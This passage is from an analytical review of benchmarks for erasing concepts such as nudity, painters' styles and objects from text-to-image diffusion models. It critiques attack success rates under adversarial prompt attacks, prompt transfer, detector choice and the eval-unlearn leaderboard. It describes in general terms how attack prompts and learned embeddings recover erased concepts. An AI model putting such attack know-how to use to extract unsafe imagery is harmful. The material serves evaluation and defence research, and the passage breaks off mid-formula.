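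*M-ErasureBench*, by Weng, Liao and colleagues, tests the removal of ten everyday things, such as cats, ships and trucks. It reports the concept reproduction rate, which is the share of pictures that still show the object, for plain prompts, adversarial prompts, and "learned embeddings", numerical inputs fitted to the concept that replace words. The last column below assumes full access to the unlearned model.

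| Method | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.47% | 66.72% | 91.07% |
| UCE | 18.47% | 36.93% | 90.40% |
| Receler | 15.00% | 14.79% | 56.00% |

The three methods rank in the same order on plain and adversarial prompts, but the gaps between them change. UCE trails Receler by 3 points on plain prompts and by 22 on adversarial ones. A reader who saw only the plain-prompt results might reasonably choose UCE because it is much faster, but probably wouldn't after seeing the adversarial results.

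Averages over ten objects hide some reversals in ranking between plain and adversarial prompts. On airplanes, ESD does better than UCE with plain prompts (27% against 36%) and slightly worse with adversarial prompts (75% against 71%). On frogs, UCE does better with plain prompts and ESD does better with adversarial prompts.

Receler's average barely changes, but its rates for individual objects do. Its rate for automobiles rises from 51% to 79%, while its rates for cats, deer and horses all fall to zero. Where a rate falls, the adversarial prompts worked less well than plain requests, so they can't be the worst case for that object, since an attacker could use a plain request instead. Taking the higher of the two rates for each object gives Receler an average of 19.0%, which is a better summary of its resistance to prompts than 14.8%.

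The picture counts don't fully match, either. UCE's adversarial rates all fit 150 pictures per object, but ESD's 84.17% for trucks fits 101 pictures out of 120 and no count out of 150. Each model may have had its own prompts, or some pictures may be missing. Neither would explain a 30-point gap between ESD and UCE, but the smaller differences on single objects deserve some caution.

When the attack uses learned embeddings, ESD and UCE differ very little, and Receler no longer appears immune. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that low attack success shows only that the tested attacks failed. They favour an audit that bypasses the prompt by giving the model a partly denoised picture containing the concept and measuring whether the model can finish it. In their tests, models unlearned with methods that block adversarial prompts still complete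 such pictures.

How much this matters depends on who has the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can feed in embeddings or half-finished pictures, but a customer of an online service can usually only type prompts. It is also unclear what the audit detects, because the starting picture already supplies part of the answer. The audit is a stricter test than any prompt, and a method can fail it but still work for a service that accepts only text. Deng and colleagues also introduce a method designed to pass this kind of audit, so they have a stake in its becoming the standard.

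### Prompts made for somebody else's model

An attack prompt optimised against one model may work less well on another. If the released P4D prompts came from an attack on ESD and SLD, as Jain and colleagues say, then using them on UCE, MACE or any later method measures how well that attack works on a model it wasn't made for (*transfer*). This should bias the comparison against ESD and SLD and in favour of newer methods.

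Zhang and colleagues measured this effect directly by attacking a model unlearned with Forget-Me-Not (FMN), a fine-tuning method. When UnlearnDiffAtk optimised prompts against FMN, the model depicted nudity for 139 of 142 prompts. When they reused prompts optimised against ESD, the count fell to 116. With P4D, it fell from 139 to 119. A lab that used UnlearnDiffAtk to attack ESD directly, then reused those prompts on FMN, would have underestimated the attack's success rate on FMN by about 16 percentage points.

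However, the expected bias is hard to see in the public P4D file. In Jain and colleagues' results, the medium setting of SLD does badly on it (68%), but ESD does far better than UCE, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the file were biased against ESD. Whoever selected the 151 prompts may have favoured ones that work on many models. Since only the likely direction of the bias is clear, subtracting 16 points from every old result would be a mistake.

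Someone attacking an online service often can't see the model's weights and must rely on prompts that worked on other models. A shared prompt list is a realistic test of that situation, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker with the weights could do.

### Old lists on new generators

Prompt lists also become less effective when the underlying generator changes. Jain and colleagues ran the same lists on unmodified copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and FLUX.1-dev.

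| Prompt set | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, 16 tokens | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 49.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 23.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 11.8% |

Ring-A-Bell's prompts kept most of their effectiveness, P4D's lost half, and MMA-Diffusion's lost most. But a difference in detectors could account for part of these drops, because the last three figures for Stable Diffusion v1.4 may be copied from the SAFREE paper. Farashah and colleagues, who scored both generators themselves with NudeNet, found a much smaller drop on MMA-Diffusion, from 93.2% to 67.9%. MMA-Diffusion's prompts became less effective in both papers, but a 25-point drop and an 84-point drop would lead to very different decisions about whether to keep using them.

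Zhang and colleagues avoided the change of detector in their transfer test, running the prompts optimised against ESD on FMN models built from three versions of Stable Diffusion. The rate was 81.7% for v1.4, 39.4% for v2.0 and 49.3% for v2.1. They point out that the developers of v2.0 had filtered explicit pictures out of its training data, so the lower rates may be due more to what the new generators learned than to the prompts. Age alone doesn't determine how well a list works, since Gong, Zhou and colleagues, using Q16, found only a small decline on an unmodified v2.1, from 93.6% to 84.4% on MMA-Diffusion and from 97.0% to 92.0% on Ring-A-Bell.

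If a prompt list rarely elicits the target concept from the unmodified model, every unlearning method tested on it will look good. The unmodified FLUX.1-dev depicted nudity for only 34 of the 142 UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, so far fewer than 142 prompts test unlearning, and two methods with scores near zero would be almost impossible to tell apart. Papers on new generators should report the unmodified model's rate next to the unlearned model's, measured with the same detector. If the unmodified model's rate is low, they need new prompts made for that generator, but can keep the old list for comparison with earlier work.

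### What makes a tailored attack repeatable

Shared lists save a great deal of computing time. On the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used, UnlearnDiffAtk took about 26 minutes per prompt. For 142 prompts, that is 62 hours for each unlearned model, or more than three weeks for nine of them. Generating one picture for each prompt on a fixed list takes minutes. Few labs will repeat three weeks of computation to check another lab's table, so the original lab needs to release enough material for a faster check.

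The first things to report are the source prompts and the rule for choosing them. Gong, Zhou and colleagues chose the 100 prompts that produced the target most often. This is a harder starting point than a random 100, so their 83.0% for ESD isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 76.1%. They also name I2P as the source, but I2P is a collection about unsafe content, and they don't explain where the Van Gogh prompts came from. A file listing the prompts for each concept would answer that.

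Results depend on two random seeds, one for generating the image and one for the prompt search. The search seed is easy to overlook, but Mansi, Marzari and Leofante found that some search seeds did far better than average with the same budget. Labs should run the search with several seeds and report every result, because a single lucky or unlucky search can change a method's ranking.

The budget has to be a number with a unit, because "the official budget" is enough only as long as the official code never changes. Steps, queries and minutes aren't interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues ran their attack and P4D for comparable numbers of steps, but P4D took about 35 minutes per prompt. Equal effort can mean the same number of steps or the same computing time. Equal computing time seems fairer when some defences slow the model down, though it ties the result to the hardware.

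The stopping rule can be just as important. If the search ends at the first picture the detector flags, a false alarm will also end it, and the lab will record a success even though no person would recognise the concept in the picture. Running the final prompt again with a new seed and scoring the new picture with a second detector would catch many of these false alarms. The stopping rule also determines whether 40 tries count as one chance to succeed or as 40 separate chances.

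Labs should also give the exact version of the attack code, including any changes made to fit a particular defence, because the code can differ between papers. The RECE paper, for example, used substitute versions of P4D and Ring-A-Bell. Labs should release the unlearned weights too, or at least a hash of them, since an attack tailored to one copy of ESD is a transfer attack on any other.

The last item to release is the set of prompts the search produced, if necessary under the same access conditions as the Ring-A-Bell file. Another lab with the same weights and seeds can then check the published ASR in minutes without running the search. Gong, Zhou and colleagues promise to release prompt lists and output logs, among other materials.

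Publishing the prompts would also allow a better comparison. If nine methods each had 100 tailored prompts made from the same 100 sources, a lab could run all nine lists on all nine models. That would require 8,100 pictures and take under seven hours at the slowest speed Gong, Zhou and colleagues measured. Each model's result on its own list is the model-specific ASR, and its results on the other eight show transfer. If a source prompt counted as a failure for a model whenever any of its nine versions worked, the model's failure rate would be at least as high as on any single list, and every model would have faced the same prompts.

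## How the choice of concepts changes the result

Even a well-run attack test covers only the concepts the researchers chose to remove. The same method can remove cats from every picture but fail to remove dogs from most. Concepts differ in how often the unmodified model draws them, how closely they resemble other concepts, and how reliably a detector recognises them. Two studies with different concept sets are therefore different tests, even if they use the same attack, detector and base model.

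### Nudity, Van Gogh and the tench

Many papers still take their targets from a short list that goes back to the UnlearnDiffAtk tests of 2023. The list includes nudity and other unsafe content, Van Gogh's style, and a few objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their method with eleven others on three targets: nudity, Van Gogh and the tench, a freshwater fish.

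The tench is a poor concept for testing unlearning. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested eleven methods on 18 concepts. GPT-4o captioned pictures from before and after unlearning, and the score is the similarity between the two captions, or zero if the concept is still there. A successful removal scored about 0.97, so the average score is roughly the share of pictures from which the concept disappeared.

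| Method | Cat | Dog | Frog | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| MACE | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| UCE | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Receler | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

All eleven methods scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the tench. Someone who tested only the tench would rank ESD second and Receler tenth because of tiny differences between captions. Yet Receler removed all three common animals, and ESD removed none.

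The tench belongs to Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that its creator chose because they are easy to classify. Fuchi and Takagi also found that proper names are mostly easy to remove and that common nouns can be hard. That makes sense, since dogs appear in a model's training data in far more settings, and under far more names, than tench do.

These tests are small, apparently with ten pictures per concept, since nearly all the scores for the common animals are multiples of about a tenth. ESD's zeros also need some caution because Fuchi and Takagi re-implemented the methods. In M-ErasureBench, whose ten objects include cats, ESD left the object in only 26% of pictures on average, so Fuchi and Takagi's version may have been unusually weak. But a weak implementation can't explain why UCE removed every cat and only about two dogs in ten, and that gap is too large to be chance.

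### Rankings by type of concept

Four benchmarks use much longer lists. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang and colleagues crossed 60 painting styles with 20 objects. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, by Moon and colleagues, covers ten celebrities, ten painters, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. EraseBench, which Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, groups each target with related concepts that the model should keep. *EMMA*, by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), has the longest list, with 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of unsafe content.

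| Benchmark | Targets | Prompts per target | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 80 | One template | 9 |
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | 33 | 16,000 | 7 |
| EraseBench | 43 | More than 10 | 5 |
| EMMA | 206 | 21 to 31 | 5 |

UnlearnCanvas (2024) has rankings that are now mostly of historical interest, but it showed early on that a method's success at removing styles is a poor predictor of its success at removing objects. Forget-Me-Not removed the target from 88% of pictures when the target was a style and 46% when it was an object, so it fell from fifth of nine methods for styles to eighth for objects. Unlearn-Saliency rose from sixth to third. Damage to other concepts also depended on the target. The model still drew objects correctly 94% of the time after ESD removed a style, but it rendered styles correctly only 44% of the time after ESD removed an object.

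Using the sea as a target made ESD look worse. When ESD removes an object, the model tends to draw an image without clear objects, which the classifier often labels "sea" or "trees". When the sea was the target, the images labeled "sea" counted as failures. This tendency would have gone unnoticed without the sea on the list, and would have looked like a serious weakness if the list had been full of seascapes.

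Moon and colleagues found the sharpest reversals between types of concept. The numbers below show how often pictures generated from ordinary prompts still contained the target concept.

| Method | Celebrities | Painters' styles | Characters | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% |
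| SLD | 1.2% | 21.3% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.2% | 19.9% | 16.3% | 32.7% |
| Concept Ablation | 2.2% | 41.3% | 33.0% | 43.8% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% |

UCE is the best of the seven methods on celebrities and the worst on unsafe content, where it has almost no effect. ESD is last on celebrities and second on styles. Receler is more consistent, leading on everything except celebrities, where all the methods do well.

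Even with a fixed list of concepts, the ranking can depend on how researchers average the results. Moon and colleagues give the four types equal weight, so each of the three unsafe concepts counts more than three times as much as each celebrity. This gives UCE an average of 25.0%, worse than SLD's 22.8%. If all 33 concepts counted equally, UCE would rank ahead, with 17.5% to SLD's 20.5%. Papers should publish the result for each concept, because a company worried about lawsuits from celebrities would want a different average from one running a service for children.

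The benchmarks also differ in whether they include everyday objects. Moon and colleagues left them out because few people need a generator to unlearn concepts such as cars. Wei and colleagues included 79 objects, partly with content moderation in mind. Moon and colleagues are probably right about demand, but objects are easier to score than styles or "disturbing" content, so a list that mixes all three seems sensible.

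### Concepts the unmodified model can't draw

Suppose the unmodified model draws concept A in 90% of pictures and concept B in 30%. A method reduces A to 9% and B to 6%. Many papers report the share of pictures without the concept, which is 91% for A and 94% for B, so B looks like the greater success. But a method that did nothing at all would have scored 70% on B. What matters is

share removed = 1 − (rate after ÷ rate before)

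which is 90% for A and 80% for B.

A low starting rate also makes it harder to tell two methods apart. Suppose one method removes 90% of a concept and another removes 80%. Concept A then still appears in 9% and 18% of pictures, and about 110 pictures per method are enough to make that difference significant at the 5% level. Concept B still appears in 3% and 6%, and the same test requires about 365 pictures per method.

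EMMA's results for the unmodified model make this correction possible with real data. Here are ESD's results when the prompt names the target.

| Type of target | Drawn before | Drawn after ESD | Pictures without it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 10.3% | 89.7% | 89% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 96% |
| Styles | 67.8% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 97% |
| Logos | 42.7% | 9.9% | 90.1% | 77% |

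ESD removed 89% of the objects but only 77% of the logos. Its results on the two appear equal, at about 90%, because the unmodified model rarely got the logos right.

The same correction applies to retained concepts. After MACE removed one logo, the model drew randomly chosen other logos correctly in 36.9% of pictures. The unmodified model did so in 43.5%, so the removal lowered accuracy by only 6.6 percentage points.

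How often the unmodified model draws the target matters most for indirect prompts, which describe a target without naming it. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write five short and five long descriptions of each target. The long descriptions work well for objects, since the unmodified model draws the target in 77% of pictures. They also change the ranking of methods. When the prompt names the object, MACE beats UCE (98.6% of pictures without the object, against 82.6%), but on long descriptions it falls slightly behind (70.5% against 73.8%). For celebrities, the unmodified model draws the right person from a short description only 4% of the time, so every method scores above 85% on this test, and the scores are little evidence of unlearning.

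Results also vary between painters. Fuchi and Takagi also used prompts that hinted at a style without naming the painter. Van Gogh's style came back in every picture for seven of the eleven methods, probably because a starry night is enough to evoke it. No method failed that badly for Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary artist. Similarly, in Six-CD, a 2024 benchmark that Fuchi and Takagi describe, a request for an oil painting that didn't mention nudity still produced a nude about 13% of the time. Six-CD treats this as a problem of general concepts such as nudity and harmful content, but the Van Gogh result suggests that it affects some specific concepts too.

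One remedy is to keep only concepts that the unmodified model draws reliably. Amara and colleagues had people check each candidate for EraseBench and dropped the ones that models consistently drew poorly. Wei and colleagues did the same for celebrities, starting from 300 random names. However, they chose their logos by asking ChatGPT which brands were the most recognisable. Stable Diffusion may be unable to draw a logo that people recognise easily, which may explain why the logos' starting rate is so low.

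Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the UnlearnCanvas pictures before any unlearning, so that it could draw every style and object on the list. The test therefore measures the removal of recently learned concepts from a model that isn't used in practice, and those concepts may be easier or harder to remove than ones from the original training.

One drawback of screening is that it favours well-known styles. Unlearning is meant to help people like a little-known illustrator who wants her style removed, but a list of reliably drawn styles will probably leave her out. Researchers also have to repeat the screening for each new generator.

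### Concepts the detector can't recognise

A concept can also look absent because the detector misses it. Moon and colleagues used a specialised face detector for celebrities, with a reported accuracy of 98%, but used general vision-language models for styles and characters. They tested two such models on pictures with known labels.

| Concept | InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Expressionism | 92.2% | 57.5% |
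| Ukiyo-e | 72.8% | 95.5% |
| Mickey Mouse | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Winnie-the-Pooh | 80.3% | 98.7% |

The figures are the shares of genuine examples that each model recognised. Using InternVL2.5 as the detector would make ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints) seem easier to remove than it is, and using Qwen2.5-VL would do the same for expressionism. Dividing the detection rate after unlearning by the rate before also helps here, because the misses cancel out if the detector misses the same fraction of real examples both times and raises few false alarms.

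### Neighbours

The damage done by removing a concept depends on which other concepts are close to it. EraseBench tests four kinds of relationship: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), painters with similar styles, members of the same group (goldfish and guppy), and pairs that people mention together (sun and moon). For each kind, Amara and colleagues report three rates: how often the model still draws the target, how often it still draws synonyms of it, and how often it correctly draws the related concepts it should keep. The table combines these into one score out of 100, their harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three results is poor.

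| Method | Similar objects | Similar painters | Same group | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 77.6 | 41.0 | 59.7 | 75.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.9 | 47.8 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| MACE | 69.8 | 61.7 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| ESD | 61.7 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 68.5 |
| UCE | 49.3 | 60.0 | 51.1 | 77.9 |

Receler ranks first on similar objects and last on painters. UCE ranks last on similar objects and first on pairs. Receler removes painters very thoroughly, but afterwards the model renders related painters recognisably in only 23% of pictures, down from 69%. Receler does well in the benchmark of Moon and colleagues, whose list of targets alone wouldn't show this side effect, though their separate test of related words detects some of it.

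In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. They record the activity of one layer of the generator, halfway through sampling, for many prompts about the target and related concepts, and treat each prompt's recording as a point in a high-dimensional space. The overlap, κ, is the share of the target's points that have a related concept's point within the typical distance between two target points. It is 0.89 for dog, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

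The number of neighbours hardly affects a concept's overlap, because one very close neighbour raises it more than six distant ones do. Horse has seven neighbours and castle has six, but "mare" alone gives horse an overlap of 0.78.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt can still produce the target, and γ is the upper limit on the average shift in the layer's activity for prompts about other concepts. L describes how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as that activity shifts. If removal is perfect (ε = 0) and there is any overlap, some shift is inevitable. With the same L, the minimum shift for dog is about 3.3 times that for castle. The formula describes activity in one layer, so it doesn't predict how many pictures of other concepts will be ruined.

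The experiments broadly agree with the theory. None of the thirteen methods combined thorough removal with good preservation of neighbours. Indirect prompts recovered the target in only 3.5% of cases with STEREO, but its score for preserving neighbours averaged 18 out of 100. SEOT, which edits the encoded prompt, scored 85 on neighbours, but indirect prompts recovered the target in 24.5% of cases. STEREO's neighbour score also fell steadily as the overlap rose, from 32 for castle to 2 for dog. But 32 is already a poor score for a concept with so little overlap, so something else must account for much of STEREO's damage.

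Wang and colleagues list "puppy" and "labrador" as neighbours of dog, but a user who wants dogs removed presumably wants puppies gone as well. If those neighbours are behind STEREO's score of 2, the score may largely reflect successful removal. Wang and colleagues also list "kitten" as a neighbour of cat, while EMMA and EraseBench both treat it as another name for the target. A model that can no longer draw kittens would gain credit in EMMA and EraseBench but could lose it in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A shared concept set therefore needs to state, for every target, which related concepts a model should remove and which it should keep.

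### Concepts that appear together

Some retained concepts often appear in the same pictures as the target without resembling it. Kim and colleagues point to people in nude images, stars in Van Gogh's paintings, and fresh water around a tench. They found that several methods for removing nudity also make the model fail when someone simply asks for a person. Such a model would still do very well on an attack test for nudity.

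Kim and colleagues measure this damage by generating pictures from prompts that contain the associated word, then using CLIP to match each picture to either that word or one of the names of 80 everyday objects. The score is the share of pictures matched to the associated word. It agrees closely with human counts (a correlation of 0.905 across methods and targets). The main disagreement was over STEREO's pictures of people, in which human judges could still make out a figure that CLIP often missed.

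The score checks only one associated word for each target. A model might still generate stars but no longer be able to generate sunflowers, cypress trees and wheat fields. Checking five or ten associated words per target would be a much better test and would require generating only some extra images.

### Choosing concepts after seeing the results

With differences this large, researchers could make almost any method look good by choosing the right concepts. Fuchi and Takagi criticize benchmarks released together with a new method, writing that this "suggests the possibility of arbitrary evaluation". They name ConceptBench, which came with Forget-Me-Not, and the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark, which came with a method for editing many concepts at once. They warn about the incentive to pick favourable concepts but offer no evidence that either team did so.

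The results for UCE show how easily the choice of concepts could distort a comparison, even without bad intentions. A paper that tested UCE on cats, frogs and tench would report almost complete success, while one that tested it on dogs would report failure. The same problem affects comparisons between methods. If two equally good methods each win on five of ten concepts, a researcher who draws three concepts at random has about a one-in-twelve chance of seeing a given method win on all three. A researcher who has already seen all ten results can always pick three on which that method wins.

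In their work on associated concepts, Kim and colleagues introduce a measure alongside a method that trains the model to keep a list of such words. They also choose the word to test, and that choice could favor their method. The human counts support the measure's accuracy, but they can't show that the choice of words was neutral.

Publishing the benchmark separately doesn't entirely remove the incentive. Four people who worked on UnlearnCanvas had also developed Unlearn-Saliency, one of the nine methods it compares, and that method had the best retention when the target was an object. There is no sign that they chose concepts to favor it, and a full grid of styles and objects leaves less room for that than a few hand-picked targets.

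It is best to choose the concepts before running any tests, preferably by a random draw from a public list. Choosing early isn't enough without the random draw, because anyone who has read the literature already knows that the tench is easy to unlearn and dogs are hard. Fuchi and Takagi drew their six objects at random from two standard collections. They also left their own unlearning method, published the year before, out of the comparison.

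### The cost of a fixed list

A long list of concepts takes a lot of computing because each one requires a separate unlearned model. At the 106 minutes per concept that Moon and colleagues measured, removing all 206 of EMMA's targets with ESD would take 15 days on one graphics card. Selective Amnesia, at nearly 20 days per concept, would take about 11 years. Zhang and colleagues left it out of UnlearnCanvas for this reason, and Fuchi and Takagi excluded AdvUnlearn and other methods that needed more than five hours per concept. Benchmarks with longer lists therefore tend to exclude slow methods, which may be among the most thorough. A short list could still cover the range if it included both high-overlap and low-overlap concepts that the unmodified model draws well.

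Standard lists also encourage developers to tune their methods to the benchmark. UCE accepts a list of concepts to protect, so anyone who knows which retained concepts a benchmark checks can enter them. Something similar already happens with COCO. AdvUnlearn uses COCO prompts by default to preserve the model's general abilities, and many papers measure those abilities on COCO captions. In EraseBench, which tests other concepts, AdvUnlearn's models rendered related painters correctly in only 27% of pictures, compared with 69% for the unmodified model.

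Protecting concepts by name can also weaken the removal. When Amara and colleagues removed "cat" and protected tigers, panthers and other similar animals one by one, the model generated those animals somewhat better but gradually began to generate cats again. A developer who tunes for a benchmark's retained concepts may therefore score worse on its target concepts, so this tuning distorts the results less if a paper reports both scores.

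Organisers usually guard against tuning by keeping some concepts hidden. Suppose a new method leaves the target in 5% of pictures for the published concepts and 20% for the hidden ones. The hidden concepts might be harder. To check, the organisers can run an older method that came out before the list did, and so can't have been tuned to it. If that method leaves the target in 10% of pictures for the published concepts and 15% for the hidden ones, the difficulty of the hidden concepts accounts for about five points of the new method's 15-point gap, and tuning probably explains the other ten.

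The organisers can easily test hidden retained concepts on weights the developer has already released. For each hidden target, they have to run the whole removal again, which requires the developer's code.

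## Shared software and public leaderboards

Researchers need working code to run an old method on new prompts or concepts, and to compare several methods they need code that tests them all the same way. A few groups have built software or leaderboards for this purpose. One of the newest is eval-unlearn, which a team at Imperial College London described in September 2026. It removes many of the differences between labs, but it doesn't ensure that they use the same attack prompts, and its leaderboard also has problems.

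### How eval-unlearn runs a test

Mansi and colleagues cover twelve methods from all three families of unlearning. Eight are ESD, Concept Ablation, AdvUnlearn, UCE, MACE, SLD, SAFREE and TraSCE. The other four are Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter most for the target; CoGFD, which removes combinations of concepts; and SAeUron and Concept Steerers, which both work during sampling. The team developed none of the twelve, so it has no reason to favour any of them.

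The user writes a configuration file that names a method, one or more metrics and their settings. The program checks the settings before it loads any model, so an invalid value stops the run early. It then collects the prompts for each metric, passes them to the method in batches and scores the pictures as they arrive. Each method has a wrapper, code that takes prompts and returns pictures, so the program can test an edited model and a sampling-time filter in the same way. At the end it writes a short report with the scores and a longer one that adds the full configuration.

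Four of the nine metrics are attack success rates (ASRs), measured on I2P and under the Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D attacks. FID, the CLIP score and TIFA concern image quality. For TIFA, a model answers questions about each picture. The last two metrics, ERR and UA-IRA, combine removal with retention.

Default settings come from the original papers or from common practice, and the team fixed each method's code at its September 2026 version. The software installs under the name eval-learn. However, users who follow its *Getting Started* instructions copy the methods' code from Hugging Face without specifying a version, so they get whatever code is there that day.

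The detector defaults are also somewhat inconsistent. NudeNet's default threshold is 0.5 for I2P and Ring-A-Bell but 0.45 for P4D. For other concepts, eval-learn's *ASR I2P* gives Q16 as the default detector, while eval-learn's *Compatibility* gives CLIP.

### Whether two labs get the same attack prompts

Two labs with the same settings should get the same I2P prompts, because I2P is a fixed dataset and the program takes up to 500 prompts from the relevant category by default. For the three attacks, the program generates new prompts on every run unless the user supplies a file of existing ones. It always saves the new prompts for Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, but saves those for P4D only if the user asks.

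Ring-A-Bell is hard to repeat. Users supply their own source prompts, and the search settings in eval-learn's *ASR Ring-A-Bell* don't include a random seed. Users can set a seed for the whole run, but the documentation describes it only as an input to image generation. Two labs could therefore start from the same source prompts and still get different attack prompts. Users can also skip the search and test prompts they wrote themselves, though eval-learn warns that this will probably lower the ASR without showing that the concept was removed more thoroughly.

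MMA-Diffusion is easier to repeat because its search has a fixed default seed of 42 and, for nudity, five built-in source prompts. But this default search differs from the test that other papers ran. According to eval-learn's *MMA-Diffusion*, it does about one thirty-third of the original paper's computation and makes three attack prompts per source prompt. The five source prompts therefore produce 15 attack prompts, compared with 1,000 in the public MMA-Diffusion file.

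P4D's defaults are the least suitable for a real test. The program runs ten search steps per prompt, compared with 3,000 in the original paper, and eval-learn's *ASR P4D* calls the resulting prompts "effectively meaningless". The ten steps are there only to check that the software runs. P4D is supposed to attack the unlearned model, but the program collects the prompts before it loads the method, so P4D attacks unmodified Stable Diffusion unless the user has trained the method beforehand and supplied the weights. One of the program's "P4D" scores could therefore come from a shared prompt set and another from a model-specific attack.

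A lab can avoid most of this by generating prompts once, saving them to a file and testing every method on them, as eval-learn's *Caching Adversarial Prompts and Technique Weights* recommends. The file stays on the lab's own computer, though, so other labs get the same prompts only if the lab sends them a copy.

Reusing the file can also drop a prompt without warning. The Ring-A-Bell search saves its prompts without a header row, but the program treats the first row as a header when it reads them back, so it skips the first prompt. Jain and colleagues used different software, but a similar mistake could explain the single prompts missing from their results for negative prompting.

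### A leaderboard with very small tests

eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* reports results for nudity. It doesn't state how many prompts it used, but the rates rise in steps of 2 points on I2P, 10 points on Ring-A-Bell and about 8.3 points on MMA-Diffusion. The smallest tests that fit have about 50, 10 and 12 prompts. The table converts the published rates into counts on that basis.

| Method | I2P, of 50 | Ring-A-Bell, of 10 | MMA-Diffusion, of 12 | FID | CLIP score |
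|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 158 | 25.5 |
| MACE | 2 | 0 | 1 | 133 | 26.4 |
| SLD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 133 | 25.8 |
| UCE | 3 | 1 | 1 | 130 | 27.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3 | 0 | 3 | 126 | 25.8 |
| SAFREE | 8 | 1 | 4 | 134 | 26.3 |
| SAeUron | 5 | 0 | 2 | 196 | 24.8 |
| CoGFD | 8 | 1 | 6 | 130 | 25.5 |
| ESD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 242 | 21.4 |
| Concept Ablation | 10 | 2 | 6 | 127 | 26.1 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 231 | 16.7 |
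| Concept Steerers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 237 | 15.6 |

These tests are much smaller than the software allows. The documentation for SAFREE, Yoon and colleagues' method, gives an example of a full nudity benchmark with 500 I2P prompts and 1,000 images for FID. The 12 MMA-Diffusion prompts also differ from the default of 15. The scores were the same in June and July 2026, when eval-learn listed version 0.1.6 of the software, but the September paper describes version 1.1.2.

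Eight methods have a Ring-A-Bell rate of 0%, but each rate is based on only ten prompts. A model that depicts nudity for 31% of such prompts would still depict none on ten prompts about one time in 40 (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024), so the exact two-sided 95% interval for 0 out of 10 extends to about 31%. The best and worst methods differ by only two prompts, so even a paired test on the individual results couldn't distinguish any two of the twelve methods. On MMA-Diffusion, such a test could distinguish at most 8 of the 66 possible pairs.

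Small samples don't explain every difference from other papers. Concept Ablation fails on 20% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts here (2 of 10), but on 86% to 92% in Jain and colleagues' table. If the true rate were 86%, two or fewer failures in ten would happen about five times in a million. AdvUnlearn fails more often here, on 25% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts (3 of 12), compared with 0% of 1,000 prompts in Jain and colleagues' table. Even at a true rate of 1%, three or more failures in 12 would happen about once in 5,000 tests.

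A weaker prompt search could explain the low figure for Concept Ablation, but not the high one for AdvUnlearn. The high figure is more likely due to a differently trained copy of AdvUnlearn, false positives from the detector, or new prompts that AdvUnlearn happens to handle badly. A row for unmodified Stable Diffusion would help narrow this down. If the unmodified model also depicted nudity for only three of the ten Ring-A-Bell prompts, Concept Ablation's low figure would be due to weak prompts rather than successful unlearning. The software can test unmodified models, so this row would be easy to add.

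The FIDs in eval-unlearn run from 126 to 242, while those in Jain and colleagues' table run from 17 to 44. Small samples inflate FID, and seven of the twelve methods score between 126 and 134, so most of the gap probably comes from using too few images. But sample size doesn't explain why ESD scores 242. Its FID is nearly twice AdvUnlearn's in eval-unlearn, whereas on the *UnlearnDiffAtk* leaderboard, which computes FID from 10,000 COCO captions, ESD scores 18.2 and AdvUnlearn 19.3.

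ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers are the only methods with no successful attacks on any of the three prompt sets, but they also have the three worst FID and CLIP scores. Their images are probably so damaged that NudeNet has little left to detect. Mansi and colleagues present the leaderboard as evidence of a trade-off between removal and image quality. For ESD at least, part of that trade-off probably comes from how they set up or trained their copy of the method.

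The software's automatic tests wouldn't catch this. They cover 99.82% of the code, and new methods must pass further tests described in eval-learn's *Contributing*. These check, for example, that a method returns one picture per prompt, but they use a stand-in for the method's real code. A more useful check would be to reproduce a result from the method's original paper before adding the method to the leaderboard.

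### What the composite score rewards

The leaderboard combines its measures into a single BenchScore:

BenchScore = α · S + (1 − α) · Q

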